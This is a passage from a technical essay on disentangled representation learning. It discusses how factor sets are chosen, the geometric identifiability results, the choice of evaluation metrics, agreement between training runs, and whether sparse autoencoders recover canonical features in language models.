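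The region matters so much because the proof identifies the factors at the boundary of the data. The proof takes two descriptions of the same data and rescales each to fill a unit box. The conversion between them must map corners to corners and edges to edges. In the plane, one axis of each description must run along an edge, and the other axis is perpendicular to it, so both pairs of axes line up there. The rest of the proof extends this alignment from a corner to the interior.

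That last step needs the two technical conditions, because orthogonality and full support still permit an alternative even on a square. The Riemann mapping theorem guarantees curved coordinates that are perpendicular everywhere inside the square and whose values occur in all combinations. Near the centre, their axes are the diagonals. Farther out, the coordinate lines curve, and the four extreme combinations of values fall at the midpoints of the square's sides.

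The first condition requires the decoder to behave regularly throughout the region, including at its edge. The bent coordinates violate it because the ball responds less and less to changes in the latents as they approach an extreme combination, where the rate of response falls to zero. Under the second condition, if the angle between the axes of two factor sets stays constant when we vary each latent alone from some point, it must also stay constant when we vary them together. When we vary either bent latent alone from the centre of the square, the angle between the bent and straight axes stays at 45 degrees, but it changes elsewhere, so this condition also excludes the pair.

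Simon and colleagues defend the second condition by arguing that an effect that appears only when several factors change together would belong to none of them. But the condition compares two descriptions without determining which one to reject. If the bent coordinates were the true ones, it would exclude x and y. The condition also does not separate Cartesian from polar coordinates, because the angle between their axes already changes when the polar angle varies alone.

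Simon and colleagues trained 720 flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Models with and without the orthogonality penalty fitted the data equally well, but those with it often recovered the factors almost perfectly, while those without it consistently failed to. Performance was similar for independent and dependent factors. These results are good support for the theorem, but the data was constructed to meet its assumptions, so the experiment does not show whether photographs also meet them.

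The paper presents its result as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The result does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because that theorem allows arbitrary smooth generators.

### How far the choice has moved

The shapes in dSprites lie on a square grid with sides along x and y. The support argument favours x and y for position only because the designers chose that grid. If a researcher kept only the images whose positions fall within a sector of a ring, polar coordinates would have full support instead. The remaining images would be unchanged, and the program that made them would still have taken x and y as inputs.

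Relabelling the same images can lower a model's score from 1 to 0, but it does not change the region the images cover. Two people who disagree about the labels could examine the same dataset and agree on its shape. Under these geometric assumptions, the factor set depends on how someone collected the data rather than how someone described them.

Sometimes the physical world sets the region. A windscreen wiper sweeps out a sector of a ring because it turns on a pivot, so the support argument selects the coordinates that match the mechanism. In photographs, the camera often sets the boundary. An object can appear anywhere in a rectangular frame, and turning the camera turns the frame's edges too.

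It is also unclear which region of factor combinations counts. Simon and colleagues call full support a property of the dataset, but they also say that it concerns the underlying domain and not any finite dataset. Their example is altitude and temperature, which are related in nature but separable in principle, since a room on a mountain can be heated. If combinations count because they could occur, somebody has to decide which ones are possible. For instance, a ball can roll off the field, and without the field's boundary the theorem has no corners to start from.

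Researchers can check part of this without knowing the factors by training a model, measuring how nearly perpendicular its latents' effects are, and looking for missing combinations of latent values. Six latents with ten intervals each give a million combinations, so looking for missing ones is practical only for a few factors at a time. If a model passes and the technical conditions hold, the theorem implies that no essentially different factor set would also pass. It does not imply that the process behind the data was orthogonal. Simon and colleagues describe orthogonality as a definition of a meaningful factor, not a property to verify in a dataset, so someone who defines factors differently has no reason to accept the result.

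### Separating objects instead of coordinates

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, also define factors by their effects, but they avoid assumptions about how often factor values occur. They note that without such assumptions, orthogonality alone cannot single out one set of factors. Even when all the arrows are perpendicular and have length 1, the factors are determined only up to transformations such as rotations.

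They therefore propose other conditions on the generator. The strictest requires different factors to affect separate sets of pixels. Another allows some overlap but requires the generator's Jacobian to have the fewest nonzero entries when its columns are derivatives with respect to the true factors. A third requires the image to be a sum of contributions, one from each factor.

Under these and some further technical conditions, a model can recover each factor as a block of one or more latents. If two balls lie on a field and never overlap or cast shadows on each other, the first condition separates one ball from the other. The horizontal and vertical coordinates of a single ball affect the same pixels, so they stay together in one block, and the theorem allows any invertible change of coordinates within it. The result supports the realist on the separation of objects but does not favor Cartesian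 over polar coordinates, or the reverse.

An observer can often judge from the images whether the assumptions are plausible. Shadows, reflections and partly hidden objects violate the first condition and generally the third. The overlap condition is less strict, because when each object has only one latent, it can fail only if objects share more than half of the pixels they affect. Unlike orthogonality, the first two conditions depend on storing the image as pixels. If we stored the same image as a sum of waves, moving one ball would change the strengths of nearly all the waves, and the two balls would no longer affect separate values.

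### Local factors from a chosen distance

Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, gives up the idea of one factor set for a whole dataset. The method looks for factors around a single data point. It takes two inputs: the probability density of the data, and a metric, here a rule for measuring the length of any small change to the data. The candidate factors are the shortest paths that lead away from the point, and their directions come from the matrix

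D = ∇² log ρ − ⅓ Ric.

Here ρ is the density relative to the metric, ∇² stands for its second derivatives, and Ric describes the metric's curvature. The method picks perpendicular directions in which D is diagonal. If the diagonal entries all differ, these directions are unique apart from order and sign.

On a flat plane with ordinary distances, the curvature is zero and only the density matters. For a Gaussian with variances 4 and 1, the diagonal entries of D are −¼ and −1, so the method finds the long and short axes. When the variances are equal, the entries are equal and no direction stands out. The same happens inside a uniform square, where the density is flat and D is zero, although the edges would still identify x and y under the support argument. If the data cluster around a ring, the directions are locally polar, with one pointing outward and the other along the ring, so they differ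 from point to point.

Cunningham tested Riemannian ICA on data with about 32 known factors in four geometries, including a sphere and a flat torus, each recorded in two coordinate systems. The factors it recovered had an average correlation of 1.00 with the true factors in all eight cases. FastICA, a standard method for linear ICA, reached 0.99 on one dataset recorded as angles but only 0.54 on the same data recorded as sines and cosines. Riemannian ICA therefore removes the dependence on the coordinate system used to record the data.

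The selected factors also depend on the metric. Cunningham supplied the correct metric and density in these tests. For real data, the proposal is to take the metric from a pretrained encoder, but two encoders can give different metrics. If a Gaussian is round under ordinary distances, a metric that doubles horizontal distances makes the method select x and y, while one that doubles distances along a diagonal makes it select the diagonals. The user can check whether the diagonal entries differ without knowing any factors, but cannot tell from the data which metric to use. The calculation also requires too much compute for typical pretrained models.

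### Circles and intervals

None of the conditions on the Jacobian separate factors that eventually return to their starting value, such as hue, from factors that do not. The Jacobian describes small changes, and a short piece of a circle looks like a short piece of a line, so a measurement at a single point cannot distinguish the two. The support theorem does not cover hue either, because it needs factors whose range has two ends.

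Gupta and colleagues leave the choice of geometry to the researcher. In their model, FactoMap, for example, they joined a row of sites into a ring. For images that vary in both hue and size, they compared a flat grid, a cylinder that joins the ends of the hue scale, and a cone on which the hue circle grows with the object's size. They chose the cone because recolouring a large object changes more pixels than recolouring a small one. According to their analysis, the effect of a hue change grows in proportion to the object's width, while the effect of a size change grows roughly with the square root of the width. They report that the cone separated the two factors best.

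A β-VAE trained on the same images scored close to FactoMap on aggregate measures, and higher on one of them, but no single latent covered the full circle of hues. The latent most closely tied to hue covered only part of the circle, and that part varied with the starting image.

The choice of a circle can be partly checked without labels. When Gupta and colleagues used the flat grid, the learned images still tended to wrap around in hue, which suggested that the grid had the wrong shape. The taper of the cone is harder to check. They measured it by rendering images with slightly different hues and sizes, which requires access to the program that made the dataset and to the factors it used.

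## How to evaluate a representation when the factors are a choice

The geometric assumptions in the previous section select factors only when the data satisfy them, and for most datasets nobody knows whether the data do. Researchers still have to compare models, and they usually do so with disentanglement scores, each of which measures how closely a model's latents match one set of factors on one dataset under one metric.

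### Two models that trade places

Let an object's position be uniform over a disc. One model's latents are x and y, and another's are the distance and angle from the centre. Both preserve the position exactly. The table gives their MIG, with each factor divided into 32 steps.

| Latents | Scored against x and y | Scored against axes turned by 45° | Scored against distance and angle |
|---|---|---|---|
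| x and y | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance and angle | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The Cartesian model wins easily in the first column and loses in the other two. A paper that reported only one column would give a correct number, but its ranking would depend on its choice of labels.

The choice of metric can affect a representation's score as much as the choice of labels. Joshi and colleagues computed the mean correlation coefficient for latents that were random noise. With half as many latents as labelled samples, the noise scored 0.83, because with so few samples some latent will correlate with almost any factor by chance. They advise using far more samples than latents and reporting a random encoder's score next to the model's. An encoder that kept only one factor out of ten got a perfect score of 1, because the metric only scores the pairs it can match.

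### Declaring the factors, or trying several

The easiest response is to state the factor set and give a reason for it. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* includes the reason in its definition, under which only task-relevant properties are factors. The part of the representation assigned to a factor must be sufficient, meaning it keeps all the information the image contains about that factor, and minimal, meaning it contains no other information. If the task changes, the factors change and so does the score, by design.

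A task often justifies including a property without justifying particular coordinates for it. A robot arm may need an object's position, for example, but many coordinate systems can describe that position. A declared factor set also helps only readers who share its purpose. Carbonneau and colleagues regard the selection of factors as specific to each application. They recommend reporting a separate result for every factor, because an average can hide poor results on one or two of them. Separate results also let readers ignore factors that don't matter for their own application.

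A researcher can instead score the same latents against several plausible factor sets and report the range. In the example, the scores range from 0 to 0.96 for the Cartesian model and from 0.25 to 1 for the polar one. This requires no new training, and readers can see that the ranking is unstable.

But the average depends on which sets somebody chooses to include. The Cartesian model leads by 0.48 to 0.25 when the average covers the first two columns of the table, but the polar model leads by 0.62 to 0.48 when it covers the first and last. No list can be complete, because every rotation of the axes and every polar origin gives another candidate. Some labels also can't be converted. The colour factor in MPI3D is one of six named paints, and no formula puts "olive" and the other five on a shared hue scale in any useful way.

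The range of scores is therefore more informative than the average, if the paper also gives the highest possible score for each set of factors. On the disc, the highest possible score is 0.96 for x and y, which are slightly dependent, and 1 for distance and angle.

### Scoring whole properties

An evaluator can also score blocks of latents instead of single axes. All the latents that describe position form one block and all those that describe colour form another, and the evaluator checks only that the blocks stay separate. Carbonneau and colleagues support this for practical reasons, since properties such as angle and colour fit better in two or three dimensions than in one.

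*Learning disentangled representations via product manifold projection* (2021) trained a model of this kind on 3D Shapes. Six of its ten latent subspaces came to encode the designers' six factors, one each, and the other four collapsed to a single point. Giving the subspaces more dimensions made the reconstruction error fall faster and did not lower the score on a version of MIG adapted to subspaces. *GDLAM* (2026), which presents a model for pretraining embodied agents, uses a simpler method. It adds up the information that each group of latents carries about each factor, then computes an existing score called modularity as if each group were a single latent. Its main results report this group-level score.

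The evaluator has to merge the factors along with the latents, because a position block loses points if x and y are still listed as separate factors. Once position is a single factor, both models in the table get a perfect score, and so would a model with any rotated, curved or stretched coordinates for position.

This approach does not distinguish Cartesian from polar coordinates, which is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether colour leaks into position. It does not help someone who wants a slider that only moves an object sideways. The division into position and colour is also a choice. A model with separate latents for x and hue − x, the mixed factor from the grid world, would score badly under this division, even if the only available actions were glides and hue steps.

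### Searching for the best directions

Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, keep one direction per factor but do not require it to be a latent axis. To find the direction for wall hue, for example, they encode images that share one wall hue and differ in everything else, then use principal component analysis to find the direction in which these codes vary least. They repeat this with other hues and take the direction that agrees best with all the results. Finally, they project the latents onto the directions for all the factors and compute the usual scores.

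They applied the method to seven kinds of model, each trained ten times. On 3D Shapes, the average MIG changed as follows.

| Model | Latent axes | Best directions |
|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| AVAE | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| WAE | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| RAE | 0.03 | 0.33 |

The AVAE went from fourth place to first, and the RAE from last to third. Both use encoders without noise, so they lack the diagonal noise that pushes an ordinary VAE's factors towards its axes. Their low scores in the first column came largely from the position of the axes. The AVAE had separated the factors well, along almost perpendicular directions.

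The search handles only rotations. It would raise the score of the Cartesian model in the first table from 0 to 0.96 when the factors are axes turned by 45 degrees, but would not improve it when the factors are distance and angle. Images that share a distance from the centre lie on a circle, where x and y vary equally in every direction, so no direction has the least variation.

Finding the best directions requires labels, which a person using the model may not have. For this reason, Eastwood and Williams declined to rotate latents before scoring. Scores with and without rotation serve different needs, and reporting both, as Saha and colleagues do, shows how much of a low score is due to rotation.

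### Agreement between training runs

Criteria that use no labels don't depend on the designer's list of factors. The most common check is to train a model several times and see whether it learns the same representation each time. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, by Nelson and colleagues, defines precisely what this check can establish.

Let f₁ and f₂ be the encoders from two runs that both reached the lowest possible loss. The representation is statistically identifiable, up to a tolerance ε, if

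‖f₁ − h(f₂)‖ ≤ ε

for some correction h of an agreed kind, such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if every such encoder f satisfies

‖h(f) − u‖ ≤ ε,

where u stands for the factors that produced the data. The symbol u appears only in the second condition. To write it down, somebody has to assume that a particular set of factors exists and is the one to recover.

The first condition also requires choosing which corrections h to allow. A run that learned x and y agrees with a run that learned the two diagonals if h can be any rotation, but not if h can only reorder latents and flip their signs.

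The difference is large in practice. Nelson and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 image classifiers that differed only in their training run, and measured the mismatch between their representations as a share of the size of the latent space. The mismatch was 0.38 when they paired latents one to one, and 0.21 under the best rigid alignment (a rotation, with an overall rescaling). The arrangement of the images was therefore much more similar between the two runs than the axes were. Applying independent component analysis to each model separately reduced the mismatch to 0.31. In two copies of a small language model, Pythia-160M, it closed only a quarter of the gap between one-to-one pairing and the best rigid alignment.

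Nelson and colleagues also prove a structural result under stronger assumptions. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, and the generator must nearly preserve distances, so that equal changes to the factors change the image by about equal amounts. A model that reconstructs the data perfectly, with a decoder that also nearly preserves distances, then approximately recovers the factors once ICA has fixed the axes. These assumptions favour some coordinate systems over others. A small change in angle moves an object farther when it is far from the centre than when it is close, so the assumption that distances are nearly preserved disfavours using angle and distance from the centre as factors.

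To test the result, they trained plain autoencoders and applied ICA to the latents. On 3D Shapes, ICA raised the average modularity (how nearly each latent tracks a single factor) from 0.34 to 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE. On MPI3D, it raised modularity only from 0.42 to 0.44, while a β-TCVAE reached 0.51. Following earlier work, they used labels to pick the best training settings, so these are best-case scores. They also computed modularity against the designers' factors, which here take the place of u.

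Nobody can supply u for photographs, so *From Core to Detail* uses agreement between runs instead. This is a sound minimum requirement, because a feature that disappears when the random seed changes is hard to use in later work.

### Letting a task decide

The remaining response is to give up a general score and ask how well the representation serves a task. This makes it explicit that the evaluation depends on a purpose. For a given task, one set of axes can also measurably outperform another, as Nelson and colleagues showed in an experiment on cell images.

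They took OpenPhenom, a large model trained on microscope images of stained cells, and trained a classifier on its output to recognize cells with a particular gene disrupted. Differences between batches, such as which plate held the cells, are the main nuisance, so they tested the classifier on plates not used in training. They compared three versions of the same representation, all rescaled to have uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance. The first used the principal axes, the second used the axes found by ICA, and the third used a random rotation.

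The numbers below are the probability that the classifier ranks a disrupted sample above an untouched one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Gene | Principal axes | ICA axes | Random axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

The ICA axes gave the best results for all six genes, though by small margins, even though the three versions contain exactly the same information. The gains depend on the classifier, which consisted of decision trees that use one coordinate at a time. Such a classifier does better when the useful information is concentrated in a few coordinates, as it was with ICA. An ordinary linear classifier can undo any rotation, so it would have done equally well on all three versions. A task therefore favours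 certain axes only when some part of it uses the axes one at a time.

Good performance on one task is also weak evidence of good performance on another. Plachouras and colleagues found that models with similar task performance could differ substantially in how well they separate factors. This difference matters when someone needs to change one property of an image and leave the rest unchanged.

### Choosing the factors after seeing the latents

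All of these responses become less reliable if the evaluator looks at the latents before choosing the factors. For example, a model might score badly against x and y. A researcher then plots the latents, sees that they resemble distance and angle, rescores the model against polar coordinates and reports a score of 1. That may be a real discovery, but almost any model would score well if researchers chose the factors to match its latents.

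Let z be the designer's factors, and suppose the latents are h(z) for some invertible function h, however complicated. If we choose w = h(z) as the factors instead, each latent equals one coordinate of w, so disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1. Every invertible representation is therefore perfectly disentangled relative to its own coordinates. The scores remain 1 on new test images, because the latents equal w on those images too.

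Researchers who interpret neural networks have run into the same problem. To argue that a network carries out a certain algorithm, they look for a map that matches the network's internal activations with the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that such maps always exist if nothing restricts them. Its experiments with increasingly complex maps, from rotations to invertible neural networks, showed that matches could appear even for networks that had not learned the task. A match is therefore weak evidence that a network carries out the algorithm unless the researcher has limited which maps are allowed.

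The same remedy works for factors. A researcher can fix a short list of familiar coordinate systems before looking at the latents, which leaves few chances to fit the labels to them. A researcher can also take the factor set suggested by one run and test it on others. The polar pattern on 3D Shapes passes a version of this test, since Zietlow and colleagues found it in four separate runs.

### Language models, where nobody designed the factors

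Researchers who study large language models have no renderer or table of factor values, and many use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of latents, only a few of which are active for any piece of text. Each latent has a direction in activation space, and people often find that it responds to a recognizable topic or phrase. Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the model's true features.

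Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested that hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and two for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B.

The first experiment tested for completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A better reconstruction meant the smaller SAE had been missing information, while a worse one meant it already contained similar information, which was now counted twice. Latents whose direction was unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. Between the two smallest SAEs, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents were of this type, including one for the phrase "make sure". Smaller SAEs therefore omit some features entirely,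 rather than just describing the same features more coarsely.

Some of the other latents each resembled several latents of the smaller SAE, suggesting that they were combinations. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. Training rewards having few active latents, which favours learning "blue square" as a single unit in the larger SAE. Choosing between one factor with nine values and two factors with three values each is a choice of grain, like the one a dataset designer makes. Here, the size of the SAE and the sparsity penalty help determine the grain.

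To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 directions of a larger one. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and described each direction with about four of them. For example, it split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language model descriptions of the parts and had it pick the original latent from five options. It picked correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

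This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs are not atomic, but weaker evidence that their parts are atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the researchers also chose its size. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task, though they have no method for predicting which that will be.

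A newer approach is to invent the missing table of factors. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a random direction in a 768-dimensional space, adjusted to overlap as little as possible with the others, and about 34 are active at a time. Many features form trees, so that a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, on the grounds that real language models also have more features than any SAE has latents.

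The best type of SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the features its latents matched, where 1 is perfect. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available but the SAEs failed to separate it fully. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum test because the data has exactly the linear structure that SAEs assume.

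Success would be harder to interpret, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the features. They matched the typical size of the activations to a real model, but they acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly features should depend on one another. The trees also fix in advance how finely concepts are divided. A golden retriever activates two directions at once, one for "dog" and one for the breed. An SAE could describe it almost as accurately, and with fewer active latents, by using a single latent that points along their sum. The benchmark counts that latent as a mixture because its program added the two directions separately, just as dSprites penalizes a latent that encodes distance because its program took x and y as inputs.
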